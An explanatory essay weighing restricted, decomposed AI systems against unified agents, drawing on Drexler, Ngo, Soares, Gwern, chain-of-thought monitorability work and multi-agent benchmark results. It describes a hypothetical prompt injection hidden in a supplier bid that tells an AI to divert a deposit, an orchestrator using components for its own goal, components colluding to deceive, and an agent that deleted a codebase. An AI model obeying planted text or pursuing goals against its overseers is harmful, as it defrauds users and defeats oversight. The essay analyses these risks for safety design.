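# Can a restricted, non-unified AI system compete with less restricted rivals? Auditability against capability

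## What is a restricted, non-unified AI system?

A restricted, non-unified AI system is a group of AI components that perform a task together, each with limits on what it sees, does or decides. A component is one call to an AI model, or one agent with a defined role. A unified agent, by contrast, is a single AI system that holds all the information about a task, plans the work and carries it out. Supporters of the restricted design expect it to be easier for people to check. They include the engineer Eric Drexler, who has argued for organising advanced AI as a set of bounded services. Critics reply that such a system would be brittle, meaning that its performance would fall sharply on cases it wasn't prepared for, and that developers who accept fewer limits would beat anyone who built it. People use "restricted", "auditable" and "competitive" in several senses, so these claims can't be assessed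 until the words are defined.

### Replacing a supplier

Suppose a company that sells kitchenware wants a new supplier of cardboard boxes, and three manufacturers have sent bids. The company asks AI to compare the bids, check the contract, place an order and pay a deposit.

A unified agent would handle the whole job, so it would have the three bids, the contract with the present supplier, the draft of the new contract, the purchasing manager's emails, a login for the ordering system and authority to pay from the company's account. All of this would be part of its context, which is the information it can use at a given moment, including its memory of earlier steps. Suppose the cheapest bidder insists on starting deliveries in January, but the existing contract obliges the company to keep buying from its present supplier until the end of March. An agent with both the bid and the contract in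 its context can notice the conflict. It might ask the bidder to start later, or work out whether three months of surplus boxes would cancel out the saving.

In the divided version, a bid component receives the three bids and the specification for the boxes and returns a ranked table. A contract component receives the old contract and the new draft and returns a list of dates and obligations. An ordering component can fill in one kind of form. A payment component can pay only suppliers that the finance department has approved, and only the amount on a matching order. An orchestrator divides the task among these components and combines their results. Splitting a task this way is called decomposition. If a component meets a case it cannot handle or is not allowed to handle, such as a bid priced in a foreign currency, it passes the case to a person or another component. This is called a handover.

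The bid component never receives the information about March. The company will discover the clash only if the contract component lists the date and the orchestrator, or a person reading both outputs, puts the two together. In a different accident, one of the bids contains a line of hidden text instructing any AI that reads it to send the deposit to an unfamiliar account, an attack known as prompt injection. The unified agent reads that line and has the power to make payments. The bid component reads the same line but can't make payments, though it could still distort the ranking or copy the instruction into its table. The same separation that kept out a useful fact also keeps a hostile instruction away from the money. Most of the disagreement about restricted systems concerns how often each case arises and how serious the consequences are.

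### Four restrictions that need not go together

The divided version changes four things at once, and a developer could change any one of them alone.

Such a system restricts context, since each component sees only some of the documents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) mention this kind of isolation between agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a statement that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries prepared around a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. Their example is Anthropic's Managed Agents framework, which separates the contexts of sub-agents and also caps how far agents can delegate to one another and how many can run at once. Isolating context does not by itself limit what a component can do, so four components could each see a single document and still each have full access to the bank account.

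It may also restrict task breadth, the range of tasks that a system is built or allowed to perform. A system that can only do purchasing is narrow in this sense, but it could still be a single agent with access to every document and the authority to pay. Conversely, a company could build a divided system from components that would each write poetry or debug software if asked.

Limits on actions are the most familiar of the four because computer security has long had a name for them, the principle of least privilege. As Bengio and colleagues define it for AI agents, an agent has only the capabilities its current task requires, and these change as the task proceeds. The payment component might gain its authority when a manager approves the order and lose it once the deposit has been sent. OpenAI's Codex agents, which write software, run with network access off by default and can edit files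 only in the active workspace. Such an agent is restricted in what it does but still unified, because it has the whole programming task and plans it from start to finish.

The remaining restriction is that components must communicate in a form people can read. In the supplier example, they exchange tables and lists that a purchasing manager can read. They could instead exchange long strings of numbers taken from inside the models, which might carry more information, but nobody at the company could understand them. A developer can apply the same rule to a unified agent by having it write out its reasoning in ordinary language before it acts.

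The restrictions above don't require weaker models, because they apply to the system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other parts such as a user interface or a content filter. The company could use the same top-of-the-range model for all four components and for the orchestrator, giving it different documents, instructions and permissions each time. It might choose small models for some roles to save money, but that is a separate decision with its own effects. If a team of small models loses to one large model in an experiment, researchers can't tell from the result whether the team lost because the work was divided or because its models were smaller. For a similar reason, researchers try to run matched comparisons, in which each system is allowed the same amount of a stated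 resource, such as tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

### Auditability, monitorability and interpretability

Auditability is how well an outsider can establish what a system did, why it did it, and what it could have done. Bengio and colleagues use the word more narrowly. They call an agent auditable if authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both during the work and afterwards, and they use a separate word, legibility, for whether people can understand the decisions. A complete log of ten thousand tool calls would let an accountant reconstruct the purchase of the boxes, but it might not show her why the second-cheapest bidder won. A log of events also can't establish what the system could have done, because that depends on its permissions. The accountant can rule out a payment by the bid component only if she can confirm that it had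 no access to the bank.

Monitorability is one part of auditability. It is a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's behaviour from the agent's written reasoning, its actions or both. The monitor is often another AI model. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a model that explains itself faithfully in French to a monitor that knows no French. That monitor can't use the explanation, even though it may contain all the needed information. The paper also distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning matches the process inside the model. A monitor can succeed with an incomplete account as long as it reveals the relevant property, such as that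 the agent is about to cheat.

Guan and colleagues measure this by multiplying two rates: the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches, and the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. If a monitor for payments made for a bad reason catches 80% of them and clears 90% of the sound payments, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags every payment scores zero because it clears none. The score covers one property at a time, and an agent may be easy to monitor for cheating but hard to monitor for flattery.

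Interpretability here means how far people can understand the way a model represents concepts and computes its answers internally. Machine-learning researchers more often use the word this way, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses it for the meaning of a system's output in light of the system's purpose, and reserves "explainability" for an account of the underlying mechanisms. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether the newer interpretability techniques are broadly useful, or better than simple alternatives that treat the model as a closed box. Dividing the supplier task does not solve this problem, because each component is still a model whose internal workings people understand poorly. Any gain has to come from the permissions and from the messages passing between components.

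### The safety tax

A safety tax is the extra cost or lost performance that a safety measure causes, compared with the same system without it. Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* uses the term "alignment tax" and describes both ways of measuring it.

Some invented figures for the supplier example show how the two measures differ. Over 100 purchases, the unified agent gets 95 right and uses €10 of computing on each. The divided system can also get 95 right, but it needs extra checking passes and uses €14 on each. At equal performance, the tax is (14 − 10) / 10, or 40%. If the divided system is limited to €10 per purchase, it has to skip the extra passes and gets only 88 right, so at equal cost the tax is seven percentage points of accuracy. Which figure matters more depends on the price of a mistake. If a botched purchase costs the company €500, seven more of them cost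 €3,500, while the extra computing for all 100 purchases costs €400, so the company should pay for the computing.

Leike illustrates the tax with a model that has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unrestricted rival, which doubles the computing and makes the tax 100%. (The essay also gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. Counting only the extra answers, as in the two-answer case, would make it 30%.) More attempts help when a component has the information it needs but sometimes makes mistakes. They don't help a bid component that was never given the March deadline, and no amount of spending would then restore equal performance; only a change in the restriction would. The tax can also include costs other than computing. If a manager on €36 an hour spends ten minutes approving each purchase, that adds €6, which brings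 the cost of the divided system to €20 and raises the tax from 40% to 100%.

Writers easily switch between the two measures. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one and is easier to monitor. It used the term "monitorability tax" in one passage for the additional computing and in another for a small loss of capability. The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that people on average preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, to answers from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

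### What "competitive" means

In the narrowest sense, a restricted system is competitive if it performs the task as well as its rivals, for example if each gets 95 purchases right. In a second sense, it is competitive if it gives the buyer equal value for money after counting computing, staff time and the cost of errors. People also call a system competitive when its developer can keep its customers, or its lead over other developers, while offering it.

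Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, similarly distinguished between performance, cost and date, meaning whether a developer can have the system ready as early as its rivals. He added that the importance of each depends on the contest. In one of his scenarios, the first AI project to pass a threshold improves so fast that it gains a decisive advantage, and a rival system that is twice as capable at half the price loses because it takes 100 days longer to build. In another, the world economy changes over several decades, so a delay hardly matters, and cost and performance decide the outcome.

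Whether a system keeps its customers or its lead therefore depends on more than the system itself. The divided purchasing system could match the unified agent on accuracy and still lose buyers because it costs 40% more, or keep them because their auditors insist on separate approval of payments. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in the long run in a market where customers can switch easily. He based this on the structure of the market, not on measurements, and his argument assumes that customers see the higher price and place no value on what they get for it.

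### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Singapore Consensus considers restriction in terms of risk, which Bengio and colleagues hold generally grows with three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at the task). AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is highly intelligent in one domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would combine autonomy with intelligence, but they judge that it would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control because it could only drive. Systems with all three properties are the hardest to control.

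They describe a way to limit each property. Sandboxing limits autonomy by confining an agent to an environment where it can affect little; they cite an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. Machine unlearning limits generality by suppressing what a model can do in chosen high-risk fields, such as dangerous biology. It makes models safer but also prevents some legitimate uses, and researchers have struggled to make the suppression last. Limiting intelligence means matching the model's strength to the difficulty and danger of the job. The safety tax might well be negative here, since many people ask chat systems for simple facts or summaries that a cheaper model could supply.

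Overall, they conclude that such methods are "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications". They say this in a single line, without estimating the gap or choosing among the three meanings of "competitive", so it counts as the considered opinion of a large group of specialists rather than a measurement.

The scheme fits the four restrictions only in part. Limits on actions reduce autonomy and limits on task breadth reduce generality, but restricted context and readable messages have no direct counterpart in it. The scheme also applies most naturally to a whole system, which can have properties that its parts lack. The bid component has almost no autonomy and the payment component needs almost no intelligence, but the assembled purchasing system chooses a supplier and spends the company's money. Bengio and colleagues note that individually harmless requests can be unsafe in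 combination. To assess the risk of the divided system, one has to examine the orchestrator and the messages it relays as well as the components.

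## Could bounded services match a unified agent?

Much of the dispute goes back to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote it between 2016 and 2018, when discussions of the dangers of advanced AI mostly concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that would plan, act and repeatedly improve its own program. Drexler argued that people could get the same range of work from a large collection of services. A service performs a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time, as when a program translates a document from Polish into English and then stops. He called the collection comprehensive AI services, and meant "comprehensive" to be as broad as "general" in AGI. He also claimed that the design solved a range of problems "without sacrificing efficiency or generality", which amounts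 to a safety tax of zero.

### Covering broad work with narrow parts

Curing cancer is a very broad task. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had used it as an example of how an AI agent could go wrong, since an agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replied that nobody carries out cancer research as one task. Some people develop laboratory techniques, others run experiments or model the biology, and others decide which projects get money. Doctors treat the patients, and regulators oversee all of this work. Separate AI systems could take over the technical and managerial jobs, and another could describe each research proposal by its likely effects on people, so that human overseers would know what to examine. No single system would need the goal of curing cancer. Drexler found it hard to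 imagine developers training one generic system to do all of these jobs.

A fixed set of services would still fail on any task that nobody had foreseen, so Drexler's collection includes services that build new services. No single job requires every skill, he reasons, so a system can be general if it can keep adding skills as people ask for them. He starts from the hypothesis that AI will gradually automate all human tasks. Those include the tasks that make up AI research, and automating them would make new services arrive faster. This doesn't require an agent that rewrites its own program, because the improvement happens in the developers' tools and the finished products stay fixed while people use them.

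The system must also match each request to the right service. Drexler pictures a space of tasks in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile on a floor. Neural networks already represent sentences, images and products as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar things. A system could represent a request this way and call the service whose numbers are closest. Drexler notes that the retailer Alibaba used a fast search of this kind to recommend products, with billions of items and customers. If no service covers a request, a slower system trains a new one, perhaps starting from a neighbouring service. If that fails, a still broader system searches for a suitable network design, training method and data. Each fallback covers more tasks but uses more resources and takes longer the first time.

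The Alibaba case shows that the lookup works at scale. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because the nearest service is the right one only if the system has represented the request correctly. When the kitchenware company asks for a ranking of three bids for cardboard boxes, this looks like a bid-ranking task. Only someone who already knew about the contract with the current supplier would see that the task also needed the contract service.

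Drexler's other evidence concerns specialisation. An organic chemist, an accountant and a mechanical engineer can train at the same time, and companies can employ them in separate jobs, because each needs little of what the others know. He also cites a 2017 translation network in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small networks. The design increased the network's capacity about a thousandfold with only minor losses in computational efficiency, and the experts specialised without anyone assigning them roles. This is good evidence that dividing labour can be efficient, but it doesn't show that dividing it along lines people can follow is efficient, since a single training process shaped the experts and Drexler himself calls their specialities "peculiar".

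Drexler also thinks critics are wrong to start from a unified agent, because a restricted system then looks like that agent cut into pieces, with something lost at every cut. Engineers usually start with separate components, such as those for vision, planning and speech recognition, and assemble them into a product such as a self-driving car that talks to its passengers. On this view, the unified agent takes extra work, because somebody has to pack functions that already exist separately into one system. Drexler acknowledged that others had criticised his model for its potentially high development costs, but his answer describes how engineers build such systems without estimating what they would cost.

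### Where unified agents keep an advantage

Drexler does not recommend splitting knowledge between separate systems for every task. A good translator may need to know about sport, chemistry, history and people's motives, and to use all of it to translate one sentence. For such tasks, he would let a single program know a great deal about the world but restrict it to taking in text and returning text.

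Speed is another exception. In missile guidance or high-frequency trading, waiting for a person to approve each action loses the advantage, and Drexler expects competition to push people into handing such decisions to AI. He sees much less pressure to hand over long-term strategy, because people have time to choose among several options, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest excellent options.

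Four years after the report, Drexler (2023) put the contrast in new terms in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, where he wrote of giving very advanced capabilities a more manageable form, "open agencies rather than unitary agents". In an open agency, some models generate alternative plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan with the critics' help, and separate agents carry it out within a schedule and a budget.

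Drexler allows that a unitary agent may be efficient and harmless for a narrow task such as playing a board game or driving a car, which one person with quick reactions does today. The open agency is meant for work that takes many skills over a long period, such as building a factory, deploying a communications network or developing a drug. For such work, he argues, merging planning, decisions, management, labour, reporting and auditing into one opaque process would be expensive and would only appear simpler.

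Lenders financing a factory want to see a plan before they release money, and the building inspector has to be independent of the builder. If a single process plans the factory, builds it and reports on its own progress, the lenders and the inspector have nothing to compare its reports with. Merging these roles doesn't simplify the work either. Something inside the process still has to choose a site, order the steel and detect when the foundations are late, but outsiders can no longer see these steps.

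Drexler's argument is incomplete as a comparison of the resources each design needs, because he gives no figures for merging the parts or for coordinating them. A developer could also make a unified agent write out its plan, stay within a budget and submit to an outside auditor, so these safeguards don't distinguish the two designs. The difference is that the open agency has a separate planner, critic and builder, and further evidence is needed to show whether this separation helps an auditor.

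### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, responded to Drexler's report in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written the month the report came out and after several conversations with Drexler. He agreed with much of the report. He too expected AI services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. But he objected that it is hard to ensure each service is safe if the services are powerful, and hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent if they are weak.

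One reason Ngo gave is that many complex tasks don't split into separable parts. His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He had built that impression from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay. A summary would leave out whatever the summariser hadn't realised the writer would need. The example is convincing for essays like his, but it doesn't show how much valuable work resembles them. Experiments that divide real tasks among agents are better evidence of that.

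Ngo objected to the requirement that people specify what each module does and how it connects to the others, or even that they understand it, but he didn't object to modules themselves. By 2019, systems trained end to end, with one training process adjusting everything between the raw input and the final result, were already beating systems whose stages people had designed. He argued that people don't know how the best thinking is organised, so a structure they can follow will probably be worse than one that training discovers. Without the requirement, however, one could call each lobe of the human brain a "service", and one would learn nothing about safety from the label.

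This seems right for a tightly connected skill such as recognising speech, where nobody needs to read the intermediate steps. It is less convincing where the work already passes through documents. Contracts, purchase orders and reports on drug trials are readable because several parties have to rely on them, and a unified agent would have to produce them too. Readable connections also have commercial value because they help a developer find faults and build new products on old components. The size of the penalty must therefore depend on where in the system the readable messages come.

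Ngo also argued that separate AI services could duplicate one another's faculties. A person uses much the same memory, language and reasoning to draft a contract as to plan a holiday. If many AI services need the same faculties, it would probably be more efficient to build them once, in one system. It would be better still if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Ngo thought such a system would be the sort of AGI that people were worried about, rather than a service.

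Even if every component were safe, something would have to combine them for unfamiliar jobs. Ngo argued that this orchestrator, which he called an overseer, would need to understand the world broadly, plan very well and follow a plan for as long as it took. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the components to pursue it. For example, the orchestrator in the purchasing system has no access to the bank, but it can send the payment component an order that looks genuine. Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer by dividing the orchestrator too, into bounded services that propose, check and schedule. Their disagreement would then be about how well a divided orchestrator could compete.

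Letting a person choose among plans gives some protection against a dangerous planner, though perhaps less than one would expect. A manager who picks one plan out of 1,024 supplies at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. A two-kilobyte plan contains 16,000 bits, so nearly all of its content comes from the model that wrote it. To supply up to 1,000 bits, she would have to choose the better of two versions a thousand times. But rejecting a dangerous plan takes only one bit, so the protection depends mainly on whether she can recognise the danger.

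Ngo also expected firms to remove such managers. Once a chief executive can't improve on the strategy that one AI suggests or on the way another carries it out, the firm has no reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, possibly with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In his report, however, Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because each higher level of decision they gave up would bring more risk and less benefit. The history of chess counts against Drexler's view. For about a decade a person and a program made a good team, but then the person's mistakes made them mostly a liability. Company strategy lacks the fixed rules and undisputed winner of a chess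 game, however, so the human role may last longer there.

### Two other objections: Soares and Gwern

Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, expected one of two results if developers split AI into services. Either they would fail to capture the heart of intelligence and the separate AIs would be too weak to matter, or one of the components would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of making AGI safe.

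Ngo thinks more powerful services are both more dangerous and more useful, which leaves room for a tolerable compromise. Soares sees little such room because he expects a system's abilities to spread suddenly across many fields once it reaches a certain point, while the training that made it safe fails to spread with them. He also judged the services by an exceptionally demanding task, since he took Drexler to be proposing that people equipped with narrow AI would do something decisive enough to end the danger from AGI. Services too weak for that could still run a purchasing department very profitably, so his verdict of "too weak to matter" does not settle whether a restricted product could sell.

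Drexler's open agency does not require weak models, because it defines roles and the relations between them without limiting how capable the model in each role can be. As in the purchasing example, one very capable model could fill every role.

That reply makes the other half of the dilemma harder, since the system now consists of powerful components that nobody can fully trust. Drexler accepts this and argues that the components can check one another. Several systems propose answers to a problem, and others look for flaws in those answers. Each gets only the information relevant to its task and keeps no memory between problems. Proposers and critics have opposing objectives, and a single honest critic can stop a deception even if all the others have joined it. He claims that under these conditions, adding more untrustworthy components can make the whole system safer, but this depends on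 the critics not having the same faults.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues against a different restriction, which limits an AI to classifying, predicting or advising while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern calls such a system a "tool AI" and one that acts on its own an "agent AI". Agents are worth more economically, Gwern argues, because they can do the job as well as advise on it, without waiting for a person at each step. Gwern also argues that agents should become more intelligent than tools. On this view, all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, in which a system learns which actions to choose by seeing the results of earlier ones, and an agent can apply that skill to its own learning, for instance by choosing which data to study.

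The economic argument is strong against a rule that people must approve everything, but few of the designs discussed here contain such a rule. Drexler counts self-driving cars among his services, and the payment component can pay an approved supplier without asking anyone. The argument about intelligence is more fundamental. Drexler could answer that a separate development system can choose the data and run the training, and the developer can then freeze the product and release it. Modern language models also acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, before developers trained them to act. So a system can become quite intelligent before it becomes much of an agent, though it might have become more intelligent still with the freedom Gwern describes.

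### What foundation models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared. GPT-2's successors are foundation models, which a developer trains once on a very broad range of data and then adapts to particular tasks with little extra work. Drexler had not allowed for them. For example, he thought it implausible that the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving could be to train one system by trial and error, because it was hard to transfer learning even between similar games. Foundation models largely avoid that difficulty by learning from general data first.

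The effect on costs can be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that a separate network costs €10 million to train for each task, while a foundation model costs €500 million to train and €1 million to adapt to each task. For 100 tasks, separate networks would cost €1 billion and the foundation model €600 million. The next 100 tasks would add another €1 billion for separate networks, but only €100 million for the foundation model. For 20 tasks, separate networks would be cheaper, at €200 million against €520 million. The general model saves more as the range of work broadens, much as Ngo's argument about shared faculties implied.

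A foundation model makes it easy to share abilities across tasks, but one agent need not handle the whole of each job, because the same model can fill separate, restricted roles. Ngo's argument therefore counts much more against training a new narrow model for every task than against dividing a system into roles. Small specialised models also cost less to run. A company that only needs translation can adapt a general model and compress it into one that still translates acceptably at a fraction of the price, whereas an AI that advises a chief executive may need the broadest abilities available.

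Shared models weaken the checks that Drexler relies on. If the planner and the critic derive from the same foundation model, both can inherit its faults, and the critic may overlook the mistakes that the planner tends to make. The company could use another developer's model as the critic, but it would have to pay for a second supplier, and only a few firms can afford to train the best foundation models. That concentration could help supporters of restriction, because fewer developers would have to agree to a common limit.

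In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model of AI development fitted reality "quite well", although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. The claim of a good fit is easier to defend because his model is so abstract. A hundred narrow networks count as a set of services, and so does one general AI model that a program calls a hundred times with different instructions. Ngo had complained in 2019 that "service" was a fuzzy notion that might stop making sense for much more powerful AI. Now that foundation models exist, the useful comparison is between a divided system and an undivided one built from the same foundation model.

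### Four premises

The critics' arguments point towards a conclusion about developers, namely that those who restrict their systems will lose to those who don't. Showing that restriction has a cost isn't enough to establish this. None of these writers sets the argument out in full, but it needs four premises:

1. Restriction lowers performance on broad tasks, or raises the cost of the same performance.
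2. The loss matters enough to users to change what they choose.
3. Rivals do not bear a similar loss.
4. The rivals' advantage lasts long enough to decide the contest.

Most of the original dispute is about the first premise. Ngo's essay example, his doubts about readable interfaces and Gwern's case for agents all support it, while Drexler denies it for any work that already has a natural division of labour. If Drexler is right about purchasing, the divided system gets 95 purchases out of 100 right at €10 each, just as the unified agent does, and its developer has no disadvantage. The premise also has to hold for the tasks that customers pay for. A system that writes poor essays because nobody can divide an essay sensibly may still be excellent at invoices, and some critics expect narrow systems to fail mainly on unusual cases.

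Suppose the first premise is true and the divided system gets only 88 purchases right. A buyer might still choose it, for instance because her insurer charges less for it. On the critics' side, *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because this makes business sense and their users want it. The piece appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of superhuman AI. Demand for agents counts against systems that can only give advice, but less so against systems that act within limits, since a customer who wants an AI to book her flights may not want it to have her medical records as well.

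The argument against restriction assumes that no common rule binds the rivals. If the law required separate approval of AI payments in all purchasing software, purchasing would become slower everywhere, and no seller could win customers by avoiding the delay, even if users disliked it very much. Ngo thought it unwise to rely on global coordination to stop people building agents with unlimited goals, because it is hard and people are generally bad at it. Drexler is not much more hopeful, and wrote that AGI would probably arrive unless people actively prevented it. But a rule for one kind of software in one market would require far less coordination than preventing AGI worldwide, so pessimism about preventing AGI need not extend to such a rule.

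The rivals' advantage might also be real but brief. A competitor could offer a unified purchasing agent in March that gets seven more purchases right, and by June a better underlying model could help the divided system catch up. If most customers have signed contracts for the year, few will have switched by then. How long an advantage must last to matter depends on the contest. In Kokotajlo's scenario of a rapidly self-improving project, 100 days was enough to decide the outcome. Ngo expected unified agents to overtake services eventually, because their internal structure would be more efficient and they would work harder at improving themselves. Drexler replied that before then, people with very capable services could use them to build up their defences, so a unified agent that arrived later would face a world prepared for it.

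In each of these cases, one premise is false, the others can still be true, and the restricted developer keeps its customers or its lead. An experiment in which a divided system is 10% less accurate supports only the first premise, and a survey of what buyers want supports only the second. Someone who considers each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the probability of all four at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Rejecting the argument wouldn't show that restricted systems will succeed, because a developer whose restrictions put it at no disadvantage can still lose to a rival with a better model or a lower price.

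## What does dividing a task among agents cost?

The case against restricted systems assumes that restriction makes a system worse at broad tasks or more expensive to run. Researchers can test part of this assumption with matched comparisons between a single agent and a group of agents that use the same model. They divide the work hoping to improve performance, so they don't limit the agents' permissions or check whether an auditor could follow what happened. Their experiments measure how dividing the work affects performance and running costs, but not the effects of a complete safety design, which would also withhold information and permissions and might stop to wait for a person's approval.

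### One agent against four kinds of group

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. They tested each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements, keeping the instructions and tools the same. One model was unavailable for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

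The simplest arrangement was a single agent. In the independent groups, several agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Other groups had an orchestrator, which also checked the agents' results over several rounds. In a fourth arrangement, the agents discussed the task with one another without an orchestrator. The fifth, a hybrid, had both an orchestrator and some discussion. The groups with an orchestrator and no discussion most resemble the divided purchasing system.

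| Benchmark | Work | Single agent's success rate | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | A junior financial analyst's research | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
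| Workbench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, groups of agents with an orchestrator completed 63.1% of the tasks, 28 percentage points more than single agents, a relative increase of 80.8%.

Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. A single financial agent searched the news and then the company's filings, and covered too little of the material. In a group, one agent read about news and regulation, another studied the filings, and a third looked at the effects on the company's operations. None needed the others' results to start.

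Planning in Minecraft was different. To make a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into the crafting grid and made the wall. In a group of three, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the stock of materials and the third made the wall. But the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the stock, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The messages between the agents used up tokens that the group needed for planning.

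These results give some support to both sides of the older dispute. Drexler expected dividing a task to work where the labour divides naturally, as it does in financial research. Ngo's claim that many complex tasks don't split into parts fits the Minecraft results, although researchers have had success with long puzzles by cutting them into very small steps.

A developer who divides a system for safety only needs the division to do little harm to performance. With an orchestrator, the loss was 0.8 percentage points on office tasks and 1.6 on software repairs. The software figure is uncertain because each configuration attempted only 20 repairs, and the margin of error for one configuration was about 20 points either way.

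Groups of agents used much more computing than single agents. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns, each a round of reasoning and response, while groups with an orchestrator took 27.7 and hybrid groups took 44.3. The number of turns also rose faster than the number of agents. The curve Kim and colleagues fitted gives about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six.

It isn't clear how strictly they matched the two sides. They describe the match in one place as an equal limit on iterations and in another as an equal total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token as groups with an orchestrator. Both succeeded at almost the same average rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, so by that measure the groups must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the groups owed some of their results to extra computing and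 would have done worse on a truly equal budget.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict success rates from inputs including the strength of the AI model, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's success rate on the task, and several measures of coordination. According to this statistical model, extra agents help less as the single agent improves, and they stop helping once it completes about 45% of the tasks by itself. Beyond that point, the remaining room for improvement is too small to offset the overhead of coordination.

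In the model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*b*, where *b* is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The threshold is the point where this effect is zero, at *b* = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155. That uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

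They call this saturation their most robust finding, and the rule held in 15 of 16 further combinations of models and benchmarks. However, it has less support in their strictest statistical test, which allows for the tendency of results on the same benchmark to be similar. In that test, the single agent's success rate still predicted success in general, but its effect on the value of extra agents was no longer statistically significant. The averages also include exceptions, so the 45% threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. On office tasks, single agents were far above 45%, but groups that discussed the work still did 5.6% better. On command-line tasks, single agents were below 45%, and adding an orchestrator made results much worse.

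The model's fit is modest. For configurations held out of the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success rates, or 41% with a better measure of each AI model's ability. A simpler version using only the AI model's strength and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%. The full model was better at ranking the arrangements, and picked the best of the five for 87% of held-out configurations. It predicted success rates poorly on an unfamiliar benchmark, so the kitchenware company could not rely on it to estimate how many purchases a divided system would get right.

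If the rule of thumb is roughly correct, developers will have less reason to divide work to improve performance as models get better, because single agents will pass the threshold on more tasks. A developer who divided a system for safety would then increasingly be at a disadvantage that its rivals had no reason to accept.

### Errors that pass between agents

When agents divide a task, one agent can act on another's mistake. If the bid component misreads a price per hundred boxes as a price per box, the orchestrator may order from the wrong supplier, and the payment component will then pay a deposit on that order.

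Kim and colleagues estimated how much such errors grow, giving the single agent an error amplification factor of 1. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents, whose work nobody checked, 7.8 for groups that relied on discussion, and 4.4 for groups in which an orchestrator checked results before combining them.

These factors estimate, from the records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. For finished tasks, the study puts the group's failure rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. In the statistical model, error amplification had no detectable direct effect on success, though it seemed to do more harm on tasks that single agents already did well.

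The independent groups are also an extreme case, since Drexler's open agency has critics whose job is to find mistakes. The orchestrator's checks seemed to help, as single agents failed to use a fact they had already established in about 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for groups with an orchestrator. But these agents all had the same tools for looking things up. An orchestrator in a restricted system might notice that a fact was missing but not have permission to look it up.

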